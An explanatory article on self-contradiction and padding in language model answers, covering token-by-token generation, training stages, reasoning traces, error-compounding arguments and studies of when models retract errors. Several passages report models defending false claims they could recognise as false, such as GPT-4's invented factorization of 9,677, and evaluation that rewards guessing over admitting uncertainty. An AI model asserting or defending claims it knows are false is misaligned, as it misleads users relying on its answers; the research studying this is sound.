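# Self-contradiction and padding in language model answers

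## How a language model writes an answer, and what counts as contradiction or padding

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, from the text so far, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them for code, calculations and facts. Some of the answers contradict themselves: a solution appears, and a few lines later the same answer treats it as broken. Some carry text that the question never needed. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and gets this (invented) reply:

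> Here is a function that returns the average of any list:
>
> ```python
> def average(xs):
>     return sum(xs) / len(xs)
> ```
>
> Actually, this fails on an empty list, because it divides by zero. This version handles that case:
>
> ```python
> def average(xs):
>     return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else None
> ```
>
> In summary, the first function is short, readable and correct for every list, which makes it a solid choice for your project.

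The sentence that begins with "Actually" is a *retraction*, an explicit statement by the model that something it has just written is wrong. The summary is a worse problem, because a user who trusts it will ship a function that crashes. In the summary, the model writes that the first function is correct for every list, but a few lines earlier it wrote that the function fails on an empty one. This is *self-contradiction*, two claims in one answer that cannot both be true, with neither withdrawn.

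*Reversal* is the wider term, for any change from one answer to an incompatible one within a response, whether or not the model acknowledges it. The reply above has two reversals. The model openly switches from the first function to the second, then switches back without saying so. *Padding* is text that one could remove without losing anything the question called for. The summary is padding, and it is also one of the two statements that contradict each other. The first function is padding too, since nobody needs it once the second is there.

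### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) apply the usual method of making tokens to the string "abcababc". The most common neighbouring pair is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, which shortens the string to "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", and replacing it with e leaves "ede". Applied to a large body of English, the same method produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most of the common words are single tokens.

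Given a prompt *x* and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer *y* of *T* tokens is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. Writing this way is called *autoregressive generation*, and the prompt and the answer so far make up the *prefix*. The formula can represent any probability distribution over sequences, so the restriction comes from the procedure that developers build on it. The model picks a token, adds it to the prefix, and picks the next one without changing earlier ones.

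This holds even for *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Baptista and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer overall, because a slightly less probable token now may lead to a much more probable continuation. Checking every possible answer is infeasible, since with ten thousand tokens to choose from, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible twenty-token answers.

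Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, compare the process to dictation, in which a speaker cannot take back a word but hears it and can add something. They asked a Llama 3 model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker, but the model named the Oder and then added, in the same sentence, that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. The wrong name was already part of the prefix, so the model could only add more text. This is a single example from a model with three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, but larger autoregressive models write under the same constraint.

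Most systems do not take the top token every time. They draw one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has raw score $z_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, its probability is

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

If there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the probability at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Near zero, the draw becomes greedy decoding. Systems usually discard the least likely tokens before drawing. In the set-up Fingscheidt and colleagues describe, the software keeps the 20 most probable tokens, narrows those to the most probable ones that together hold 95% of the remaining probability, and then drops any that are still below 5%. The same question can still get different answers on different runs, and an unlucky early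 draw stays in the prefix for the rest of the answer.

One entry in the vocabulary is the *end token*, which isn't text and which the model produces to finish its answer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) defines the length of an answer as the first step at which this token appears. It proves that the process is equivalent to the model choosing at every step whether to stop and, if it continues, which token to write. Nothing fixes the length beforehand. If the end token has a probability of 0.7 at the point where an answer is complete, three runs in ten will go past that point, and the model will then be continuing a different text.

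Models have to learn where to stop. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) studied this in models that write medical reports. Models whose training left out the end token, which marks the end of a report, gave it little probability near the point where the reference report ended, while those trained on it showed a clear peak there. Giving the end token extra weight in training made reports less likely to run on too long, but it could also make them break off too early.

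### What each stage of training adds

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the expected sum of $\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the text, which training tries to maximize. The resulting *base model* has a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

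Next comes *fine-tuning on example answers*. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the objective keeps its form but counts only the tokens of the response:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the logarithm of the product given earlier, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The model therefore learns to assign high probability to the example answers, including their endings. OpenAI recommends that training examples end with the stop token in its guide to the response format of its open-weight gpt-oss models.

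Up to this point, the model has only learned by imitation. *Preference training* uses judgments about which of two whole responses is better. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict these judgments, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this part of training, summarizes this stage's contribution as taste.

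In *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a program compares the final number with the known result or runs the code against tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward. The program does not check the rest of the text, and no one has to judge how well it is written. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training for correctness in general pushes a model towards the expected answer without directly constraining whether the response repeats itself or contains two incompatible statements.

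Not every developer follows this order or uses every stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained in this order, and reports that reinforcement learning helped more after preference training than straight after fine-tuning. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), that model practised mathematics, puzzles and code first, and chat and style came last. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training altogether. It is therefore risky to blame one stage for the habits of models in general, since preference training can't explain padding in a model that never went through it.

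### The reasoning trace and the final answer

Many current models write out their working, called the *reasoning trace*, before they write the *final answer*, which is the part the user receives as the result. In the OpenAI format, the model writes both in a single stream of tokens. One marker opens a channel for analysis, another opens a channel for the final answer, and the software around the model shows the user only the second channel. The model generates both parts by the same token-by-token procedure, and the trace is part of the prefix when the final answer begins.

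The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the use of a trace with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered that it was a sugar cube and then had to explain how a white cube could be dark. A model with a trace tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It wrote that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit well, then ranked the coffee beans higher in the next sentence. The trace is muddled as prose, but the user gets the answer "coffee bean", which the model wrote with the rejected candidates already in its prefix.

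When the same change of mind appears in the final answer, the wrong solution comes first, where someone in a hurry will copy it, and the reader has to work out which version stands. The damage can also last because final answers stay in the conversation history. OpenAI tells developers to drop old traces before the next turn, unless the model was in the middle of using tools, which removes any candidate the model rejected in its trace. But the broken `average` function is part of a final answer, so it stays in the prefix for the rest of the conversation.

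Researchers do not quite agree on how to judge an open correction in the final answer. Wang and colleagues count it as a fault, because it leaks working that the user should not see. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, would like models to retract more often, because a retraction warns the user. They define retraction as immediately acknowledging that an answer is wrong or falls short of the request, whether or not a right answer follows. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and Jia studied models that answer without a reasoning trace. If such a model doesn't retract an error, the error stands without a warning, which is clearly worse. A model that can reason before answering can do better still by catching the mistake before it starts the final answer.

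Not every reversal in a reasoning trace is worthwhile. Yang and Jia note that reasoning models retract frequently but also explore alternatives they do not need, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists irrelevant and repetitive traces among these systems' failures.

### When two claims really conflict

Many answers look inconsistent but do not contradict themselves. Wang and colleagues needed a strict rule for a benchmark that scores contradictions, so they require the judge to find two specific passages that cannot both be true. The passages must concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions and at the same time. The answer must also keep both, without withdrawing either or offering either merely as an alternative. In one of their examples, the question asks where in a row a white-haired person with glasses is standing. The response lists that person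 as number four but concludes that the answer is the fifth.

Hedging is not contradiction. An answer that dates a bronze vessel to the late Shang dynasty, but adds that early Western Zhou is possible, makes one claim and expresses some doubt about it. An answer can also say that something is on the left from the viewer's side and on the right from the object's own side without contradicting itself. Mistakes don't count as contradictions either, because an answer can be entirely wrong and still be consistent.

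The opening example meets the test because the two claims concern the same function and the same inputs. Had the summary recommended the first function *for lists that are never empty*, the conditions would differ and the claims would not contradict each other, though the summary would still be a poor reply to someone who asked for a general function. The sentence about the Oder is harder to classify. It is a retraction if "however" withdraws the first claim, which would leave the user without the name of a river, and a contradiction otherwise. The first reading seems more natural, but a strict judge could defend the second.

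Small qualifiers matter for the same reason. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study conversations in which a later turn contradicts an earlier one by changing a qualifier. For example, a result that held "in adults over 60" later becomes a result "in adults". They do not count a real change of position as a flaw if the assistant openly flags it.

### Why length alone does not show padding

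To measure padding, one has to know how much text the question needed. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, handle this by writing a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 prompts, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. If that baseline has *B* characters and the model's reply has *L*, the excess is

$$\max(0,\; L - B)$$

The baseline is one word for a question about the capital of Australia and one line of code for a request to count the lines in a file. Borisov and colleagues say that without a baseline, the measure would not separate necessary text from the rest.

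The method relies on prompts for which a short answer is plainly enough, so it does not carry over to tasks where nobody can say in advance what the shortest adequate answer is. Removing any step from a ten-page proof may leave a gap, in which case none of the proof is padding. Even a five-word reply can be mostly padding if four of the words are pleasantries. Wang and colleagues likewise instruct their judge not to treat length, many steps or detailed explanation as faults in themselves.

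Longer answers aren't necessarily more repetitive. Cheng and colleagues measured the average unpredictability of tokens in shorter and longer outputs. In base models, the longer outputs were often more predictable, which suggests redundancy. After fine-tuning, the relationship mostly shifted the other way. This is evidence against equating length with repetition, but an unrequested history of Canberra could be full of unpredictable tokens and still be padding.

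A more direct approach is to read the answers and label their parts. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) did this for 500 responses from ten models, mostly to factual questions. It sorted the text into the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanation, conversational extras, redundant text (including closing summaries) and irrelevant text. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text on average, and irrelevant text about 18%. The models date from the generation of Llama 3 and earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

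It would also be wrong to call the other 58% padding, because explanation took up about 11.5% of the text, and explanation is the answer when a user asks *why*. Padding is hard to identify even with written definitions. Two of the researchers marked the same 50 responses and agreed reasonably well (0.76 out of 1). Most of their disagreements were about redundant text, especially restatements that also contained parts of the answer and useful detail.

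## Why a model can state an answer before working it out

A language model that opens its reply with "Yes" or "No" chooses that word before writing any working. This does no harm when the question is easy, but if the question takes several steps, the first word may be little better than a guess, and the model then generates the rest of the reply with that guess as part of its input.

### The first word and the working

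Suppose someone asks whether 9,677 is a prime number, which it is. A person could divide it by each of the 25 primes up to 97 and then answer. If a model starts with its answer, it passes the question through its network only once beforehand. The network has a fixed number of layers, so that pass allows no more successive steps for a hard question than for an easy one. The pass produces probabilities, say 60% for "No" and 40% for "Yes", and the software randomly picks a word according to them. If it picks "No", the next pass computes what is likely to follow a question about a prime number and the word "No". That is usually a pair of factors, so the model writes one, although none exists.

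Ordinary generation has no step that lets a model go back and change earlier words. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation, though some methods now let a model delete text.

When the model reasons first, each token of working takes another pass through the network and is added to the prefix, where later passes can use it. The model can write that 9,677 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, move on to 11, and give its verdict after the last division. The verdict is still sampled, but by then one of the two words should have nearly all the probability.

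Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much written working helps. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked for the sum of the numbers for several words at once. Without working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, could not reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The exact limits are out of date, but comparing the two DeepSeek models is still useful because they are closely related and one of them writes out its reasoning.

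A model could also open with "I don't know", but the way developers test models discourages it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing in this way. Their argument concerns false statements in general, but it applies especially when a model's first word is an answer it has had no chance to work out.

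### False reasons for a wrong first word

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested answer-first replies with 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, did so 98% of the time. GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right, and ChatGPT got 40%.

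Those scores are a poor measure of general ability, because every number in the set was prime and the correct answer to every senator and flight question was "No". A model that tended to give the opposite answer would score terribly. The justifications that the models gave after every wrong answer are more informative. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime, then justified this by claiming that it was 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Zhang and colleagues asked the same model about each false claim in these justifications in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

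So the models did not simply lack knowledge. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false claims to the first word, which the rest of the reply has to fit. A tendency to answer "No" cannot alone explain the results for senators and flights, where the wrong first word was "Yes" and the models rejected their own evidence afterwards. It could explain some of the results for primes, because a model with that tendency would deny both that a number is prime and that 13 divides it.

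Asking the models to think step by step helped a great deal. They made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. Raising the temperature did not help, which makes sense because the model still samples its answer before doing any working. Reasoning first did not remove the problem entirely, because the model then commits to many small steps, any of which can be wrong. In one flight question, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then listed a third that did not exist. In about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when checking it separately.

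These models are from 2023, and current ones usually reason before answering this kind of question. The experiment still isolates what happens when a model does not reason first.

### The river in Braunschweig

Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer in only a few cases. In the reply about Braunschweig's river, a small Llama 3 model did only part of this when it named the Oder and then denied it. The reply came from trials in which Fingscheidt and colleagues varied one sampling setting, the minimum probability a token needs to remain eligible. They kept the temperature at 0.8 and limited sampling to the 40 most probable tokens and then to the most probable ones that together held 95% of the probability.

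| Minimum probability | River named in the answer |
|---|---|
| None | "Ocker", a misspelling of Oker, the correct name |
| 6% | Oste, a real river in the region, but the wrong one |
| 15% | Oder, also wrong, followed by a denial |

If a token needs a probability of at least 15% to stay in the draw, at most six tokens can remain, yet the model drew "Oder". By the time it generated the denial, its false claim was part of the input, much as if the user had made it.

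Fingscheidt and colleagues compare a model's writing to dictation, using a passage from Paul's first letter to the Corinthians as an example. Paul writes that he baptized none of the Corinthians except Crispus and Gaius, then adds the household of Stephanas, then says he cannot remember whether there was anyone else. He was dictating, so each exception follows the claim it corrects. The parallel, which the researchers offer only as a hypothesis, fits a model that answers directly. A model with a reasoning trace also writes in sequence, but it can produce a rough version before the one the user receives.

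Fingscheidt and colleagues also see a trend towards truthfulness as sampling narrows, but their evidence is weak. They report only one answer at each setting, although sampling is random, and the widest setting produced the answer closest to the right name. A single example cannot show how often models contradict themselves or which settings encourage it.

### Training on correct text, writing from its own

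In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a document from the real tokens before it. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The Oker flows through Braunschweig", and the model gives "Oder" a higher probability than "Oker". Training adjusts the model towards "Oker", and the next prediction still follows "Oker", even if the model would have written "Oder". Fine-tuning on example answers works the same way. When a user asks which river flows through Braunschweig, there is no document to supply the right word, so the model has to continue from its own "Oder".

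Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how it causes a model's predictions after an error to drift away from those it would make after correct text, because every later token depends on text that contains the error.

Training on documents might also lead a model to rely on what it has written. An unfamiliar claim in a document is usually informative. If a physicist writes that a certain method is standard in the field, a reader who has never heard of it can use that fact to understand the next page. A model that predicts text does better if it makes the same inference. But when the model itself produces the claim, the claim may be a guess, which carries no new information about the world. A model that treats both kinds of claim alike will use its guess as evidence. Fine-tuning on expert answers could make this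 worse, because finished expert answers rarely retract an earlier claim.

This explanation fits the false factorizations well, but it is inferred from how training works, not directly observed. Alternatively, a model may make more mistakes after earlier ones because a document with several mistakes probably contains others. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models often got the last digit of a product wrong when they wrote the whole number themselves, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. One explanation the paper offers is that, after wrong digits, the model continues the text as one that contains errors.

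Sinha and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave the model one word per turn, and it had to add the number assigned to that word to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an earlier mistake did not make a later answer count as wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Much larger models were nearly perfect after a correct history but still became less accurate after one with errors.

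The Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at the task and so may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. It also trains the model on its own text, which narrows the mismatch. The second is that the reasoning models may have ignored the history, since their traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models that do not reason, which supports the second explanation. But the errors were spread over separate turns, so the experiment does not show that a reasoning model would be equally unaffected by a mistake in the middle of its current trace.

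### LeCun's argument that errors compound

If a model cannot take back an error, and errors are always possible, long answers would seem to be hopeless. The best-known version of this argument is by LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who was then at New York University and Meta, supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

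$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

The result depends heavily on *e*:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated this at a seminar in New York in September 2025, according to the news site PPC Land.

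The same formula has a more hopeful side. Sinha and colleagues solve it for the length at which a model still has a given chance of success *s*, with *p* as the accuracy of each step:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, so an improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps makes the feasible task ten times longer.

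*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) also derives an exponential fall in correctness as reasoning gets longer, but largely by assuming it. For convenience, the paper assumes that the chance of a correct step shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each further step. Even if the first step were certain to be right, the fifth would then be right less than 2% of the time, which doesn't fit models that add over 100 numbers correctly.

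### Whether errors are independent and permanent

Nobody disputes the algebra, but it rests on assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from an error. As *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

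Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show that errors are not independent, but the formula can still hold. If each token is right with probability 1 − *e* when all the earlier ones are right, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens has no errors is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, no matter what happens after a first mistake. Errors that cause more errors make a bad answer worse, but they don't change the share of answers with no errors.

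*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how quickly a bad answer could get worse. If the error rate after a correct prefix is $\bar q$ and earlier errors raise later rates by a factor *c*, the overall failure rate at step *t* is roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With a starting rate of 1% and *c* at 0.05, the failure rate reaches about 11% by step 50. These two values are illustrative, and the paper does not fit the formula to data.

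If *e* instead stands for the average error rate over all tokens, including those that follow a mistake, the formula underestimates the chance of a flawless answer whenever errors bunch together. Suppose answers have ten items each, and 90% of the items are right on average. If the errors are independent, about 35% of the answers are flawless. If the errors all fall in the same tenth of the answers, 90% are flawless. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) also states that dependence can raise the chance of a fully correct output, but adds that a cascade of errors can lower it. The second claim is doubtful, because a cascade only adds errors to an output that already has one.

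The assumption of a constant rate is weaker. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are easy, because grammar and context nearly determine them, and that a small number of key tokens decide whether an answer is right. They replace LeCun's formula with

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of key tokens. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others are almost never wrong, it is correct about 82% of the time. LeCun's formula with 1% for every token gives 0.004%.

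Much depends on how *k* grows. Arbuzov and colleagues expect it to grow more slowly than the answer, or to stop growing, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of decisions. But the main measurement they cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays the same, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 key tokens, and its chance of being correct falls back to 0.01%. The chance still declines exponentially, though more slowly than in LeCun's formula. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the three quantities together on one benchmark, so their account is a plausible reason to doubt the formula but not a tested replacement for it.

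The assumption that errors are permanent is plainly false as a general rule. Sawtell-Rickson gave a Llama 3 model the beginning of a sentence that named Mark Zuckerberg as the CEO of Apple. The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and gave the right company. It did not do so every time, and in some runs it carried on with a false claim. Occasional recovery is enough to change the mathematics, though. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of moving between them in either direction. If the chance of leaving the track is *e* and the chance of returning is *r*, then in the long run the model is on track for a share of the time equal to

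$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that share is 91%, and it does not fall further as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes comparing this model with LeCun's on real systems but reports no results.

Correcting a mistake only helps if the corrected answer counts as right, and that is easier to accept when the mistake is in the reasoning trace than when it is in the final answer.

### What checking added to the long proofs of 2026

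In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Teams of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Even if each line were a single token, an unchecked run would have an even chance of success under LeCun's formula only if fatal errors occurred less than about once every 19 million tokens.

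The agents made errors far more often than that, but nobody relied on a single unchecked run. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University and their collaborators, which organizes a project as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). The platform checked each statement's proof separately, relying only on the statements directly below it, so a clumsy or confused passage in one proof could not affect the next. An agent whose proof failed could try again.

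Retrying makes a long proof much more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of proving any one theorem, attempts are independent, and the checker catches every failure. The chance of proving all 29,511 theorems in the final proof on the first attempt is effectively zero. With up to 25 attempts at each, the chance of proving them all is about 99.9%. The real chances varied between theorems, but the calculation shows why a reliable checker matters more here than a very low error rate.

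Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it can't stop a team from wasting days trying to prove a false statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how agents reviewed one another's statements before starting work on them. On the last day, a reviewer missed a false statement, and another agent caught it by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. After the run, the team recompiled every proof outside the platform and built the whole tree as one project. An outside tool confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, and a second, independently written checker accepted the entire proof.

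Other long proofs of 2026 also relied on Lean. It checked OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 agents worked on that result. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages, into some 16 million lines of checked code. These projects show that autoregressive models can contribute to very long correct texts, but not that a model could write such a text correctly in one go. There is also no proof checker for factual questions, such as one about a river in Braunschweig.

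Anthropic's excerpts from the Fermat run also show agents correcting mistakes with and without outside help. On the last afternoon, a Claude agent checking a claim about maps between curves cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. It noticed the mistake in its reasoning trace, wrote "Wrong side!" and redid the calculation. Less than three hours later, an agent found that it had made the same kind of mistake in an earlier review and passed a false lemma as true. It found this error only after another agent objected.

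## How a model comes to reverse what it has just written

After a model writes a wrong answer, it can end its reply, write more text in support of the answer, or take the answer back. The Claude agent that wrote "Wrong side!" corrected itself unprompted, while GPT-4 defended a false factorization that it rejected in a new conversation. Researchers only partly understand what determines which of these a model does. Most of what they know comes from open models, because they can read and change those models' internal calculations.

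### Wrong answers that the model itself rejects

A model may fail to retract an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Yang and Jia wanted to rule that out, so they started with two kinds of question that models often answer wrongly. In one, the model must name a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. In the other, it is given the name of a celebrity's little-known parent and must name a child of that person. Models have difficulty with this even when they can name a given celebrity's parent.

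They then asked the same model about each wrong answer separately. For example, if it had named Hillary Clinton as the New York politician, they asked where she was born. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted the original request. They then gave the model the original question with its own reply cut off right after the name, and let it continue. A larger model classified whether the continuation retracted the answer, and its labels matched human judgment on 77 of 80 examples.

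| Model | Wrong answers retracted: profession and birthplace | Wrong answers retracted: child of a named parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 1.5% |

These percentages are the *recall* of retraction, the share of wrong answers that the model takes back. *Precision* is the share of retracted answers that are actually wrong. On the birthplace questions, precision was between 88% and 99%, so the models were usually right when they retracted an answer, but they did not retract most of their wrong answers.

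The larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions, so size may help. Wording matters at least as much. The 8B model's recall rose to 46% when the question began "Can you name" and fell to 6% when it ended with "Just name one". The 26% figure is therefore not a fixed property of the model, let alone of language models in general.

### The signal that drives a retraction

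Recall might be low because the model's internal state doesn't register the error at that moment, or because it registers the error without affecting the text. To find out which, Yang and Jia looked at the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). They trained a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell right answers from wrong ones in 2,400 trivia and science examples, none of which involved retraction. They then applied the probe to the hidden state right after the model had named its politician or celebrity.

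The probe was poor at separating right names from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which names the model would later retract. Yang and Jia call the probe's score the model's *belief*, and conclude that the model fails to retract a wrong answer because it believes the answer at that moment. "Belief" in this sense is a position along one direction in the hidden state, and it can differ from what the model writes when someone asks about Clinton's birthplace.

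Ordinary measures of uncertainty were almost useless as predictors. Yang and Jia measured how widely the model spread its probabilities while writing the name, and how much five sampled answers to the same question differed. These measures scored between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

To test whether the belief signal causes retraction, they changed it. They took the average hidden state after correct answers in the trivia and science examples, subtracted the average after wrong ones, and called the difference *v*. They then added or subtracted a multiple of *v* at the last token of a new answer:

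$$h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. This technique is called *activation steering*. Pushing towards "wrong" made the models retract over 70% of the time, and pushing towards "right" reduced retractions to near zero.

The steered models also retracted correct answers. On the birthplace questions, about half of the answers Llama retracted under steering were correct, roughly the share expected from retracting at random. This is good evidence that the signal controls retraction, and equally good evidence that a retracted answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the model will retract a correct answer just as readily if the signal is wrong.

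The hidden state does contain better information about correctness, but the direction that drives retraction mostly fails to reflect it. Yang and Jia trained a different probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it classified new answers of the same kind with 82% accuracy. When they used this probe to decide which way to steer each answer, recall on the birthplace questions rose from 26% to 74%, with a precision of 81%.

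### Continuing after the name

Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after the name. In 74% of the birthplace cases, unsteered Llama ended its sentence or its reply right after the name, which leaves little opportunity to retract. Steering towards "right" raised this share to 99%, and steering towards "wrong" cut it to 0.2%. When steered towards "wrong", the model tended to go on to the person's birthplace or profession. Once the prefix contains both a question about New York and "born in Chicago", the conflict is much easier to detect.

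Yang and Jia also forced the model to continue by adding the word "is" after the name. This alone raised Llama's recall on the birthplace questions from 26% to 57%. It did not help on the parent questions, where recall went from 15% to 14%, probably because a sentence beginning "Hillary Clinton is" often says what the person does and where they come from, but sentences about celebrities seldom name their parents.

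The extra word did not help the other two models on the birthplace questions either, and Olmo's recall fell from 13% to 7%. Both models rarely stopped right after the name even without it. Qwen did so in only 0.3% of cases, yet steering raised its recall from 11% to 84%, so retraction must depend on more than having room to continue.

The rest seems to involve *attention*, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it writes. Each earlier token has a weight, which sets how much it counts, and a *value vector*, which holds the information it contributes. Pushing towards "wrong" slightly increased the weight on the answer. It also changed the value vectors at the answer's last token, which the model uses when it draws on the name to process later tokens.

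To compare the two changes, Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one. With "is" after the name, copying the weights raised Llama's recall on the birthplace questions from 57% to only 59%. Copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, about as high as full steering. The comparison isn't quite even, because they copied weights for only the 48 most affected parts of the attention system but value vectors in every layer. The value vectors also explained less of the effect on the parent questions, where copying them gave a recall of 56%, compared with 82% for full steering.

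Fine-tuning works through the same signal. Yang and Jia trained Llama on answers that ended in "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". Recall on new birthplace questions rose to 85%, but precision fell from 90% to 78%. The original steering direction still worked after fine-tuning, and steering towards "right" cut recall to 28%. The original belief probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, so the model had learned more than a stock phrase. However, the training and test questions were of the same kind, so the improvement may not carry over to other subjects.

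Yang and Jia also tried steering on 188 school mathematics problems that Llama had got wrong, applying the push around the first wrong token in each solution. Pushing towards "wrong" led to a correct final answer in 38% of cases, but pushing towards "right" also did so in 18%. Some of the benefit therefore came from disturbing a solution that was bound to fail, and the direction of the push accounts for only about 20 percentage points.

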